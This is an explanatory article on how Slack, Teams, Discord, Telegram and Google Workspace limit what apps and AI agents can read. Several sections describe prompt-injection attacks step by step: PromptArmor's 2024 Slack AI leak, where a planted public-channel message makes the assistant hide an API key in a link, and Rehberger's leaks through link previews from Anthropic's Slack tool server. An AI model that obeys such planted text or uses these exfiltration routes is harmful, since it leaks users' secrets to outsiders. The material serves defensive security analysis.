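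The idea that all workspace members can be trusted is hard to reconcile with private channels, which exist because some members should not see what others write. Zha, Wang and colleagues reported an example of this conflict in *Hazard Integrated*, a study of 12 chat platforms from the same year. Their Slack app registered Google's document domain for link previews. It then received every Google Docs link that anyone posted, including in private channels the app had never joined. Slack told them this was no threat because all workspace members were trusted.

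Slack had deliberately removed the relevant runtime check. According to Slack's *App unfurls everywhere* (2020), Slack had previously notified an app about links only in conversations the app belonged to, but now did so in all conversations to make previews behave consistently. Slack also paid Zha and colleagues a bounty for reporting that slash commands could be captured, but did not accept the problem as a vulnerability when the Wisconsin team reported it.

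Relying on administrators is also optimistic. Slack and Teams both let any user install apps by default. Zha and colleagues surveyed 133 people who had administered a chat platform, and only about 21% reserved app installation for themselves, although 87% knew they could. The sample is weak, because the researchers recruited online and kept only 187 of 1,090 responses overall, but the results don't support relying on administrators. App review doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers don't see the code and developers can change it at any time.

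The platforms' reply is even weaker for AI agents, because it assumes a dishonest developer, whom a careful administrator might keep out. An agent from an honest developer can pass every review and later read a prompt injection, which may let an outsider control some of its requests without installing anything. Other apps can also give orders to an agent more easily than to Bitbucket's app, because an agent doesn't need set command words.

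### Countermeasures and their costs

Chen and colleagues proposed splitting the scope for sending messages as a user into two, one for messaging people and one for messaging apps. A file-sharing app could then message people without being able to send commands to Bitbucket. Users would have one more permission to understand, and the split would not address captured commands.

For private messages, the researchers recommended that Slack treat the text in a preview as a separate item and check the app's access to the original. An app without that access would still receive the direct message but not the preview. Slack could apply the same rule to messages that are pinned, starred or marked with an emoji, but developers might respond by requesting broader reading scopes to keep their features working. As an alternative, the researchers suggested withholding the text only when the requesting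 app had itself marked the message. This should not affect honest apps, because they would normally have access to a message's contents before marking it.

The researchers also wanted platforms to label every action that an app performs for a user. Slack did this for messages but not for emoji reactions. With the label, a receiving app could block commands from other apps, but this would also block the ones that users want.

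The broadest remedy was to ask the user to click a button before one app acts on another's message or reads sensitive data. Apps can't click buttons on either platform, so this would stop both the false orders and the private-message attack. The researchers called the idea "user-hostile", since people install these apps to avoid such steps. For clashing commands, they considered refusing to install the second app, which would penalise whichever developer came later, and asking users to choose each time, which would demand constant attention. A third option was to let users rename one of the commands.

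Companies can take some precautions without waiting for the platforms. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues advised administrators to monitor installed apps, to let only trusted apps act for users, and to consider limiting who may install apps. Channel allowlists and tool filtering are less useful against a hostile developer, who holds the token and can call the platform directly, but they can limit what a company's own agent does if they run outside the model. For example, an agent with no tool for posting as a user can't follow an injected instruction to send Bitbucket a command in that user's name.

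Even then, an allowlist could miss the private-message attack. The app requested only the user's own conversation, which an allowlist might well include, and the reply contained the private text. To catch this, the filter would have to check where the returned text came from as well as which channel the app requested.

### What has changed since

Slack still tells developers that several apps may use the same command and that it always invokes the most recently installed one. The optional scopes described earlier soften the all-or-nothing consent that the researchers criticised. In June 2026 Slack listed a new control over access to apps on its Enterprise plans.

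It is unclear whether Slack has closed the route through previews. In their October 2022 summary, the researchers still said Slack needed to add a check on a preview's origin.

Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that from late October 2025 third-party apps would by default need an administrator's consent to access Teams and Exchange content. This addresses the weak default that the attacks depended on, but it leaves existing approvals in place and, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, affects only organisations that use Microsoft's own consent policy. An administrator who approves an app still grants the same broad scopes.

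### The same two levels in Google Workspace

*Beyond the Scope* (Wan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later found similar faults in add-ons for Google Workspace, Google's suite of office tools. Google also checks an add-on's OAuth scope first, then checks the installer's role, such as viewer or editor of a file. If a viewer installs an add-on, the add-on should therefore be unable to edit the file, whatever its scopes.

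The researchers built a tool that worked through the 4,523 operations in Google's documentation. It skipped those that were safe or that depended on an operation that had already failed, and ran the remaining 1,176 under different user roles. It flagged 54, and the researchers manually confirmed that 41 were risky.

None of the 41 failures let an add-on exceed its OAuth scope; they occurred after the scope check. The paper attributes 17 to inconsistent checks of the user's role and 21 to add-ons changing file access without the administrator's knowledge. It does not explain the other three.

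One test used a spreadsheet with a hidden salary column. Google prevented both a viewer and the viewer's add-on from revealing the column, but the add-on could still read the hidden salaries by requesting the individual cells. As with Slack's previews, the platform blocked one way of reaching the data and left another open. Wan and colleagues recommend that Google apply the same detailed limits to add-ons as to people, and allow only people to change a file's sharing settings. Google already required a person to transfer ownership by hand.

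## How Microsoft Teams, Discord and Telegram limit what a bot can read

A Slack app with the right history scope can read every message in a channel it has joined. Microsoft Teams, Discord and Telegram each offer narrower access. In Teams, the owner of a team can allow an app into that team only. Discord and Telegram let a bot join a conversation but by default withhold most of what people write there. These limits suit a bot that answers direct questions, but they work less well for an AI agent that needs to know what people were discussing before they asked.

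### Three kinds of permission in Teams

A Teams app can request access on behalf of one person, within a single team or chat, or across a whole tenant. A tenant is one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment, including its users, apps and data.

A delegated permission lets the app act for a signed-in person and access only what that person can access, much like a Slack user token. An application permission lets the app act with nobody signed in and covers all the data of its type in the tenant. The names of the two kinds can differ by one word. `Chat.Read` is delegated and covers the signed-in person's chats, while `Chat.Read.All` exists only as an application permission, according to the accepted answer to Naadjie's question, *Teams Tab application permission delegated version of Chat.Read.All permissions*.

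The third kind is resource-specific consent (RSC), which lets someone with authority over a particular team, chat or meeting give an app access to it. Microsoft's *Resource-specific consent* gives the example of a person who owns two teams and lets an app read the data of only one.

| Kind | Example | What the app can read | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | `Chat.Read` | The signed-in person's chats | That person or an administrator, depending on the tenant's settings |
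| Application | `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | Channel messages across the tenant | Administrators only |
| Resource-specific | `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` | Channel messages in one team | The team's owner, and perhaps its members |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about some of these approvals. *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps* lists three administrator roles that can approve tenant-wide access, but *Grant and manage consent to Teams app permissions* reserves this for Global Administrators and lets Teams Administrators only view the requests. For RSC, Microsoft writes in one place that only owners can let an app act without a signed-in user, and in another that a team's members can too. Any member of a group chat can consent, so one person could admit an app that reads what everyone else in the chat writes, unless an administrator has restricted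 this.

Microsoft (2020) made RSC generally available in November 2020 for developers who wanted to read messages "without needing to beg an admin for access to the entire tenant". A Slack engineer had given a similar reason for the per-channel grants that Slack later withdrew. Microsoft still offers RSC, but a grant usually covers a whole team rather than a single channel. If a company puts the engineers' incident channel and the managers' summary channel in one team, an app allowed to read the first can also read the second.

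Putting the channels in different teams only partly helps. The developer lists the app's RSC permissions once, in its manifest, so both team owners receive the same request. An incident app that requests `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` and `ChannelMessage.Send.Group` can then read and post in both teams, the same four powers it would have on Slack.

Asböck explains in *Teams Apps are now generally available in Private channels* that installing an app for a team no longer adds it to the team's private channels. Someone must add it to each one, which resembles Slack's channel invitations.

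However, RSC does not cover everything an app might need to do in a private channel. In *Teams Bot*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Jesus GL (2026) describes a bot that could fetch a private channel's messages on request but automatically received only new messages that mentioned it. A Microsoft moderator replied that no RSC permission would let the bot receive the rest automatically. For that, the developer would need `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, which covers every channel in the tenant and requires an administrator's consent and a separate request to Microsoft.

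### From mentions to every message

A Teams bot with no extra permissions receives a message from a channel or group chat only if the message mentions it. Microsoft's *Receive all messages for bots and agents* explains that a bot with the RSC permission `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` or `ChatMessage.Read.Chat` receives everything people post in the team or chat. A developer who wants only the mentions can add a few lines of code to discard the rest, but that code runs after the messages reach the developer's server, so the company has to trust it.

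`ChatMessage.Read.Chat` also shows how a permission can expand without changing its name. Some developers had requested it so that their apps could fetch chat messages through Microsoft Graph. Microsoft warned them that, once their app was next installed in a chat, its bot would also start receiving every message there unless they added the filter.

Developers of AI agents want this wider access. Resolve AI sells an agent that investigates technical incidents. Its *App Permissions* page says the agent needs `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` to gather context from incident channels without waiting for a mention. A newer version of the page adds `User.Read.All`, a tenant-wide permission to read user profiles, which Resolve AI uses to match people with their email addresses. OpenClaw's *Manifest and permissions* lists RSC permissions for receiving every message in a team or group chat, and separate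 Graph permissions for media and message history. In both cases, an owner's consent to the RSC permissions covers only part of what the agent may read.

One of Microsoft's examples could lead developers to request broader access than they need. Microsoft recommends RSC for an agent that keeps a team's channel conversation on topic, but the permissions it names include `ChannelMessage.Read.All` and `ChannelMessage.Delete.All`. Neither is in Microsoft's list of RSC permissions, and the first is the tenant-wide permission in the table above.

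### What Microsoft 365 apps request

*Lost in Permissions* (August 2026) reports the first systematic measurement of the permissions that Microsoft 365 apps request. Longo, Verna and colleagues found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace, which publishes descriptions but not full permissions. They built a tool that installed apps in a test tenant and recorded the permissions each one received. It worked for only 432 apps, partly because many installations failed or needed extra steps. They added apps from the Teams and SharePoint stores and from their own university's tenant. After removing duplicates, doubtful matches and unusable descriptions, they had 1,069 apps with both a description and a list of permissions.

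An administrator who wants to compare apps before installing them has the same difficulty. The researchers tried installing a Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and the marketplace, and only Teams showed any information about permissions.

To find apps with unusual permissions, the researchers used software to sort the app descriptions into 24 topics, such as file management and AI meeting assistants. They then used three statistical methods to compare each app's permissions with those of other apps on the same topic. They flagged only the 139 apps (13%) whose permissions were unusual according to all three methods.

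The methods measure how rare an app's set of permissions is among similar apps, so an app they flag may not be requesting too much. They flagged TeamOrgChart, which draws organisation charts, for requesting too little. They also flagged Brochesia, a support tool for on-site workers, and Vizerto, an AI assistant, because both relied on RSC permissions, which few apps use. A developer who chooses these narrower permissions can therefore look suspicious.

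The opposite error, missing a real mismatch, is more worrying. HubSpot and Applauz ranked among the least unusual apps, although they were described as notification tools and requested permission to read Teams conversations. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used as a second judge, rated this a clear mismatch. The statistical methods missed it because many other notification apps make the same request.

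Longo and colleagues also examined eight flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify. Their descriptions of the individual apps support that conclusion for only four. One of the four, the desk-booking app Officely, could remove people from any chat in the organisation and delete any chat message. They judged the permissions of Brochesia, Vizerto and the workflow tool Podio to be reasonable, and TeamOrgChart had too few. The method is probably best used to choose which apps to inspect first.

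Roughly seven of the 37 AI meeting assistants requested more than 10 permissions. But the number of permissions is a crude measure of access. Brochesia had eight permissions that applied only in the teams that installed it, while a single permission, `Files.ReadWrite.All`, gave the mind-mapping app Mindomo access to files across the whole organisation.

RSC seems uncommon. Of about 2,800 apps in the Teams store, 347 (roughly 12%) listed RSC permissions. The others are not necessarily using broader permissions where RSC would be enough, since some may not read team data at all. An app with RSC permissions can also request tenant-wide access, as Resolve AI's does.

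### Discord withholds the text of messages

Discord organises its users into servers, each with its own channels. A bot's developer declares in advance which kinds of event and data the bot should receive when it connects to Discord. Discord calls these declarations intents and treats three as privileged, including one for message content.

Without the message content intent, a Discord bot is still notified when someone posts a message, but the fields for text, attachments and polls are empty. They are also empty if the bot fetches the message later through the API. Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent* lists the exceptions. A bot still gets the content of its own messages, direct messages to it, messages that mention it, and replies to its ordinary messages if the person replying leaves notifications on. A user can also right-click any message and choose one of the bot's commands,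 which sends the bot the full message.

The message content intent applies to the whole app and cannot be limited to particular channels or features. Administrators can still keep a bot out of particular channels through the server's ordinary channel permissions. In March, Discord's *Change Log* (2026) documented a method that lets a bot search a server's messages by content, author or channel. The method requires the message content intent and permission to read message history, so a moderation bot that already has both could gain an AI search feature without any new permission.

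Discord tries to control this through a review process, which it revised in June 2026. Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review* explains that a developer must apply once an app is available to more than 10,000 users, counted across all its servers. The old threshold was 100 servers. The developer has 90 days to apply and keeps access while Discord considers the request. The application must explain what the app does with the data and why commands or buttons would not be enough. Discord gives "My bot needs message content" as an example of an inadequate answer and scanning messages for phishing links as an example of a better one.

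Discord also requires developers to reapply every year because, as *A Note to App Developers* explains, a bot approved a year ago "may serve a very different purpose today". A Slack token, by contrast, keeps its scopes until someone revokes it.

Apps with fewer than 10,000 users don't go through the review. Their developers can turn the intent on with a switch, and although Discord's policies require the app to need it, Discord doesn't check. A company of 400 people can build an agent that reads every message on its own server without explaining why to Discord. Slack likewise doesn't ask for a reason when a custom app never goes through the Marketplace.

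### Telegram's privacy mode

Telegram bots run in privacy mode by default in group chats, so they don't receive most of what people in the group write to each other. According to Telegram, a bot in this mode receives commands addressed to it, replies to its messages, general commands if it was the last bot to post, and notices of events such as people joining. Privacy mode doesn't apply to private chats or to channels, where a bot that is a member receives every post.

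The developer can remove the limit by turning privacy mode off, which takes effect in a group once someone adds the bot there again. Someone can also make the bot an administrator of the group, because administrator bots always receive all messages. Relay.app's *Telegram*, a help page for an automation product, lists both options for customers whose bot isn't receiving every message.

Making a bot an administrator lets it read everything in that group while staying in privacy mode elsewhere. But the role is meant for managing the group, so someone who promotes a bot to delete spam also lets it read the whole conversation. Someone who only wants the bot to summarise the conversation has to make it an administrator or ask the developer to turn privacy mode off.

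Since May 2026, Telegram's guest mode has also let people consult a bot without adding it to the chat. When a user mentions the bot, it receives that message and any message it replies to, and can post one answer. It can't see the chat's history, the list of participants or later messages that don't mention or reply to it. Telegram's *Guest mode for bots* adds that guest mode doesn't work in secret chats or in groups with content protection. For a task such as checking a claim in one message, this access is close to ideal, since the user chooses the text and the access ends with the answer.

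Telegram shows a bot's privacy setting in the list of group members, but people can see it only after someone has added the bot (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Bot Among Us*). In the paper's survey of 374 people who had encountered bots in group chats, only 41.7% correctly identified which messages the bots could read. This is weak evidence about Telegram or Discord, because 244 participants answered about WhatsApp, which has no official bots for group chats. Still, it suggests that group members may not notice when a bot gets wider access.

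### Slack's option of receiving only mentions

Slack offers similar access through its *app_mention event*, which delivers a message to an app only if the message mentions the app and the app belongs to the conversation. If someone mentions the app in a channel it hasn't joined, Slack lets them invite it, and the app then receives that message. Slack's *app_mentions:read scope* gives the app access to these mentions but not to the rest of the channel. Direct messages come through a separate event.

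Unlike Discord and Telegram, Slack lets the developer choose whether to limit a bot to messages that mention it, and the limit depends on the token's other scopes. An app with `app_mentions:read` and `chat:write` can read and answer mentions but can't fetch the messages around them. If the developer adds `channels:history`, a mention still starts the agent's work, but the token can at any time read any public channel the bot belongs to. Even if an agent responds only to mentions, an administrator can't conclude that it reads only those messages.

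### When the agent needs the surrounding conversation

Suppose an employee mentions an agent in the last message of a thirty-message discussion and asks it to list what the group has agreed. The agent receives the request but also needs the other twenty-nine messages. Each platform has a way to provide them, but it also gives the agent messages that the task doesn't require.

| Platform | What the bot needs | What else it can then read |
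|---|---|---|
| Teams | RSC permission for the team or chat | The rest of that chat, or the team's other standard channels |
| Discord | Message content intent and access to the channel | Every channel the bot can see, on every server it has joined |
| Telegram | Administrator role, or privacy mode off | Everything people post in the group from then on |
| Slack | A history scope and membership of the channel | Every channel of that type the bot has joined |

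Teams is best at limiting a bot's access to messages it doesn't need, particularly in a chat, where the permission covers only that conversation. Discord and Telegram have stricter defaults, but an agent that needs context has to give them up. On Discord, the user could instead send messages one at a time with the right-click command, which is reasonable for one or two messages but tedious for twenty-nine. Telegram's guest mode has the same drawback, and making the bot an administrator after the discussion doesn't give it the earlier messages.

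None of these settings stops an app that can read two conversations from carrying information between them. If the personnel assistant and the guests' help desk from the earlier example shared one app in Teams, each team's owner would approve it for their own team. Both approvals could be sensible, but neither owner would have decided whether the app may pass case notes from one team to the other.

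Mention-only access would keep the notes from the guests unless staff addressed them to the bot. A guest could still send the shared app an injected instruction, but the app could not fetch the notes. However, the personnel assistant has to read the notes to work, so its developer would have to request fuller access, and the help desk would gain that access too.

For the employee's question, the developer can narrow the agent's access in the app, although the token's permissions would remain as broad as before. When someone mentions the agent, ordinary code can fetch that discussion and pass it to the model, which gets no tool for reading channels. An injected instruction in one of the thirty messages could still distort the answer, but it could not make the model open another channel.

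## The 2024 Slack AI leak: private data exposed without breaking a permission

An AI assistant can leak private messages to someone else even if it reads only what its user is allowed to read. In August 2024, PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, demonstrated this with Slack AI, Slack's feature for searching and summarising a workspace. In the demonstration, the attacker was an ordinary workspace member who extracted a secret from a private channel without joining the channel, installing an app or exceeding any permission.

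### What Slack AI was allowed to read

When a user asks Slack AI a question, Slack searches the workspace, puts the question and the most relevant messages into a prompt, and has a language model write the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Everything the model receives in one request is its context.

Slack explains in an engineering article that it fetches messages for a search answer using the access control list (the record of what a person may open) of whoever asked. The answer therefore can't use a message that ordinary search would withhold. Slack also shows the answer only to the person who asked.

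Under the first rule, every message in the context must belong to the set A(u) of messages that user u can read. For a full member of the workspace,

A(u) = P(u) ∪ W,

where P(u) is the content of the user's private channels and direct messages, and W is the content of all public channels, including those the user has never joined. An attacker with an account can't read the user's private channels but can write in W at any time. The rule therefore lets the attacker's text into the same context as the user's secrets.

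### The demonstration, step by step

The secret in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* is an API key, a credential that lets a program use an online service. Each step of the attack passed whatever check Slack applied.

| Step | Permission that applied | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves the key in a private channel with no other members | Posting in that channel | The user belongs to it |
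| The attacker creates a public channel and posts an instruction there | Creating a public channel and posting in it | The attacker has an account in the workspace |
| The user asks Slack AI for the key, and the search retrieves both messages | Reading each message | The user belongs to the private channel, and any full member can read a public one |
| The model follows the instruction and writes an answer with the key inside a link | Seeing the answer | The user asked the question |
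| The user clicks, and the browser sends the link's address to the attacker's server | None in Slack | The user is free to open links |

The attacker's message was a prompt injection that told the model to answer questions about this key with a fake loading error and a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address. Because the attacker had never seen the key, the message used a stand-in word for the model to replace. Once the user clicked the link, the attacker could read the key in the server's log without the user having typed it anywhere.

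Slack checked separately that the user was entitled to read each of the two messages, but not whether the text of one could determine what happened to the other. The second rule also held, since only the user saw the answer, but it protects private data only if the answer stays on the screen. Opening a link whose address contains private data sends that data elsewhere.

The victim was unlikely to notice the attacker's message beforehand. The attacker was the only member of the public channel, and other people would see the channel only if they searched for it. According to PromptArmor, large workspaces have so many public channels that staff can't keep track of even the ones they have joined.

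In a second demonstration, the user asked for a summary of the day's messages from a colleague, such as a manager, and received a link to the attacker's site instead. This was closer to ordinary phishing, because the link didn't need to contain private data and the harm would depend on what the user did at the site.

### What PromptArmor inferred

PromptArmor wrote that an attacker could steal anything a user put in a private channel, although it demonstrated the theft of only one key. The broader claim is plausible because the method does not depend on the secret being a key. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, likewise treated the key as only an example and was more worried about how many places an attacker could plant text.

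However, Slack's search has to retrieve the attacker's message along with the secret, so the message must resemble a question the user will ask. In the demonstration, the message named the service that the key belonged to. The search also returned messages about other keys, so PromptArmor inferred that an attacker might not have to name the secret. PromptArmor gave no figures for how often the search retrieved the planted message or how often the model followed its instructions.

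The risk from files was also an inference. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI began using files in its search answers. Slack included most file types by default but left out images, spreadsheets and objects embedded in documents. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and called an attack through files "highly likely" without trying one.

Files would matter because they could let someone outside the workspace attack. Posting in a public channel requires an account in the workspace, but an outsider could write a PDF containing an instruction in white text on a white background and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that a representative of Salesforce, Slack's owner, did not answer SC Media's question about this possibility.

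According to Slack, administrators could include all files, include only files created in or uploaded to Slack, or exclude all files. The second option leaves out linked files, such as those on Google Drive, but would still admit the PDF in this example because an employee uploaded it. Only excluding all files would keep the PDF out, and that setting would not block an instruction in a message.

Slack has since extended its search to Google Drive and GitHub, the code-hosting service, as its *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* describes. Slack requests only read scopes for these services and fetches only what the user can open. This follows least privilege and prevents the search from changing or deleting anything, but an injection can still enter the context through text the search reads. On many public GitHub projects, that text can include comments by any stranger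 with an account.

### The missing citation

Slack AI cites the original messages in its answers so that users can check them. In the demonstration with the key, the only citation pointed to the user's own private channel, so nothing in the answer would have led a suspicious user to the attacker. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results either. In the phishing demonstration, the citation did point to the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that citations were "fairly stochastic".

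At the time, Slack told customers that results "include citations to the source message". Slack now says that responses "may include citations", which is closer to what PromptArmor saw.

Later research suggests that a model's citations are not a reliable record of what influenced its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small open model answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the claims, even though the original source was still available. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it did so for 2.9%. Slack AI made the opposite error when it failed to cite a message that had shaped its answer.

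van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied another small model by swapping parts of its internal activity between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and seemed partly separate from the process that produced the answer. That doesn't explain the omission in Slack AI, because the attacker's message also named the service in the question. It does suggest that a model can answer from one text and cite another.

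A list of every message that Slack put into the context would be a more dependable record. Ordinary software retrieves those messages, so it could produce the list without relying on the model. The list would not show which message caused a particular sentence, but it would have included the attacker's message. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) says administrators can investigate who used an AI system and what they asked it. It also promises a log of what each AI assistant accessed, but only for Slack's MCP server, through which AI applications reach Slack data.

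### Slack's response

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in the first video came from a public channel, that all members could search and view public channels, and that this was "intended behavior".

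Slack's reply was correct about who may read a public channel, but the report was about what a public message could make the model do with a private one. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) described "very limited and specific circumstances" in which someone with an account in the same workspace "could phish users for certain data". Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. A spokesperson told ITPro that Slack would notify affected customers if it found any (*Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*).

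Slack was right that the attack depended on several conditions. The attacker needed an account, the search had to retrieve the planted message, the model had to follow its instructions, and the user had to click the link. The word "phish" suggests that the victim hands over a secret, but in the main demonstration the model had already put the key in the link. The user only had to believe that a Slack search answer had failed to load, which is more believable than most phishing emails.

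### Slack's present defences

Slack has not explained what the patch changed. It now describes protections called Slack AI Guardrails, which cover search answers and Slackbot, its AI assistant. According to Slack, these include safety instructions in the prompt, "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of the output. They also include content safety filters, which administrators can set to Maximum, Default or None. The Default setting is meant to block prompt attacks, among other things. The other guardrails stay on even when the filters are set to None.

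The address filter is the most relevant to the 2024 leak because it acts where data leaves. How well it works depends on details that Slack doesn't give. A filter that blocks known malicious sites would probably miss a domain the attacker had just registered, while one that permits only approved domains would block it.

The content safety filters may be less relevant than they sound. In its 2025 description, Slack says they analyse users' queries. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim asked an innocent question about a key, and the instruction was in a message that the search retrieved, so a filter that examined only the query would have missed it.

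Slack AI still mixes public and private sources. Slack's current guide says that AI responses draw on public channels as well as the private channels and direct messages the user belongs to. Administrators can turn off search answers or exclude files, with one file setting covering both search answers and Slackbot. They can also decide whether Slackbot may search the web, which matters because a web search sends a request outside Slack. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a leak from another workplace assistant that bypassed an organisation's web search controls and required no click.

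### What narrower access would have changed

Searching only one half of A(u) would have prevented this attack. The attacker's instruction was in a public channel and the key was in one of the user's private channels, so a search limited to either type of channel would have missed one of them. Slack could run the two searches in separate model sessions and show two answers, which would work like separate app identities. The user would then have to combine the answers, for example when comparing a public travel policy with an exception agreed in a private channel.

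A channel allowlist would also have helped. The attacker's new channel would not have been on it, so the attacker would have had to post in an approved channel, where colleagues might have noticed a strange message. But someone would have to maintain the list, and a search tool that omits most public channels is much less useful.

Tool filtering would have made no difference, because the model sent nothing through a tool. It only wrote text, and the user's browser made the request. A comparable control on output would allow only links copied unchanged from a retrieved message. This would have blocked the theft, because the model had to insert the key into the address. It would not have blocked the phishing link, and it would still allow a small leak. An attacker could plant eight different links and tell the model to choose one according to the private data. Each click would then reveal up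 to three bits, since 2³ = 8.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for retrieval. The researchers, all at Microsoft, regard filters for prompt injection as probabilistic and want systems to check the access rights of everyone involved before any text reaches the model. If an assistant drafts a reply from Alice to Bob, it should use only documents that both can read, unless Alice agrees to an exception. Without this rule, Bob could hide an instruction in his email that makes the assistant encode a project's revenue in a proposed meeting date, such as 7 May for $7 million. Alice might approve that draft without noticing the leak.

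The rule suits email, where Bob is an obvious participant. In Slack AI's search, only the user asks questions and receives answers, so a check of participants would pass and the key would still leak. The rule would prevent the leak if it counted the author of every retrieved message as a participant, because the attacker had no right to read the private channel. But it would then also block almost any answer that combined public and private messages. If the search retrieved public messages by five colleagues, it could add a private one only if all five belonged to that private channel.

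Fewer permissions still limit the damage. An assistant that can read only two of a user's forty private channels can't leak anything from the other thirty-eight. Within those two channels, though, a scope can't separate trusted text from untrusted text. A private support channel may contain a customer's complaint that an employee pasted in, a few lines above a password that a colleague posted for the team. Permission to read the channel covers both messages, and a search can put them in the same context.

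## A Slack tool server confined to one channel that could still leak

A channel allowlist restricts an AI agent to certain channels. It controls where the agent's messages go inside the chat platform, but not what the platform does with them after accepting them. In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger described how an agent that could post in only one private Slack channel could still send secrets to a stranger's server.

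### Where to enforce a channel allowlist

A company can enforce the limit in four places, and each has its own weaknesses.

| Place | What applies the limit | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel membership | Slack, at each request | A new invitation, a user token, or a scope such as `channels:join` or `chat:write.public` |
| Tool server settings | The server that holds the token, before it calls Slack | A stolen token, or another tool that reaches Slack by a different route |
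| The agent's own code | The program that runs the model | Any kind of message or command for which the developer forgot the check |
| Instructions to the model | The model | Prompt injection, or an ordinary mistake by the model |

Channel membership is the hardest restriction to evade because Slack checks it at runtime for anyone who holds the bot token, but inviting the bot to another channel is enough to extend the agent's reach.

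A tool server can hold a fixed list of channel IDs. If the model calls the tool with a channel that isn't on the list, the server returns an error and sends nothing to Slack. An injected instruction can't change the list, since the model supplies only the channel and the text. But the server's Slack token still has its full permissions. A programming agent that can also run commands on the developer's computer might find the token in a settings file and use it to call Slack directly.

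OpenClaw, the open-source assistant mentioned earlier, makes the check in the agent's own code. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, operators must list channels by ID, which is stable, and not by name. If an operator enters a name by mistake, OpenClaw ignores all messages from that channel, which is inconvenient but doesn't weaken security. However, another filter, which drops messages that mention somebody else and not the bot, fails by letting them through if OpenClaw can't establish the bot's own Slack identity.

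An instruction such as "only post in the incident channel" is the weakest form of allowlist. It may prevent accidents, but the model reads it alongside any instructions from an attacker.

Wherever the list of allowed channels is kept, reading and posting should have separate lists. Suppose an agent reads eight project channels and posts a weekly digest in a ninth. A single list that permits both actions must include all nine, so information can pass from any channel to any of the other eight, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 flows. A read list of eight channels and a write list of one allow only 8 flows. The agent can't repeat what people say in the digest channel because it can't read that channel, and an instruction planted in one project channel can't make it post in the others, where other agents might read the message.

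Slack's membership check can't keep the two lists separate, so the tool server or the agent's code has to. OpenClaw has five switches for groups of Slack actions, but none that separates reading messages from sending them. An operator can get finer control by choosing which tools are available in each channel, and even for each sender, but this takes more work to set up.

### One private channel and a link

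When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published example tool servers on GitHub, including one for Slack. *Security Advisory*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that a company could allow this server to post only in one private channel. A team might then let an agent post without approval for each message, since the worst outcome would seem to be an unwanted message among colleagues.

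The server did not turn off link previews, and data could leave as follows:

1. A user asks the agent to analyse a document or file in which an attacker has planted an instruction.
2. The model follows the instruction and uses one of its tools to obtain something confidential.
3. It calls the posting tool with the permitted channel and a message containing a link to the attacker's server. The confidential text is part of the link's address.
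4. The tool server passes the message to Slack, which confirms that the token has `chat:write` and that the app may post in the channel.
5. Slack's servers fetch the address to make a preview, and the attacker reads the confidential text in the log of requests.

The channel restriction holds throughout the leak, since the message goes only where the company allowed it. The leak doesn't require anyone in the channel to be dishonest or even to open the message, whereas the 2024 Slack AI leak required the victim to click.

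Rehberger demonstrated the leak with two of Anthropic's applications. In one demonstration, a developer used Claude Code, a programming agent, to analyse a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent took an API key from the developer's `.env` file, where programs often keep credentials, and put it in a link. Rehberger noted that three different Slack preview programs send requests when the link is to an image, so the attacker receives the data more than once. In the other demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document posted for the team. An instruction in the document made the agent copy the latest message from another Slack channel into a link in the team's private channel.

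A separate read list would have prevented the Claude Desktop leak if it had left out the channel that held the message. It wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code leak, because the key came from the developer's disk, not from Slack. Registering one Slack app for reading and another for posting wouldn't have prevented either leak if the same model session could use both.

Human approval could have stopped both leaks. Most AI applications ask the user before calling a tool, but Rehberger expected many users to turn this off over time, and posting to a private team channel is an obvious action to stop checking. A user who did check the request would still have to notice the data in a long web address, because the destination channel would look correct.

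### Disclosure and severity

Willison had described this risk nine months earlier in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024) and passed on Rehberger's advice about the two settings that turn previews off.

Rehberger reported the flaw in Anthropic's server on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, though Rehberger didn't know whether the report was the reason. Anthropic had no plan to fix security flaws in its archived servers and agreed to public disclosure. Rehberger published the advisory because people were still using the server and would not receive a patch.

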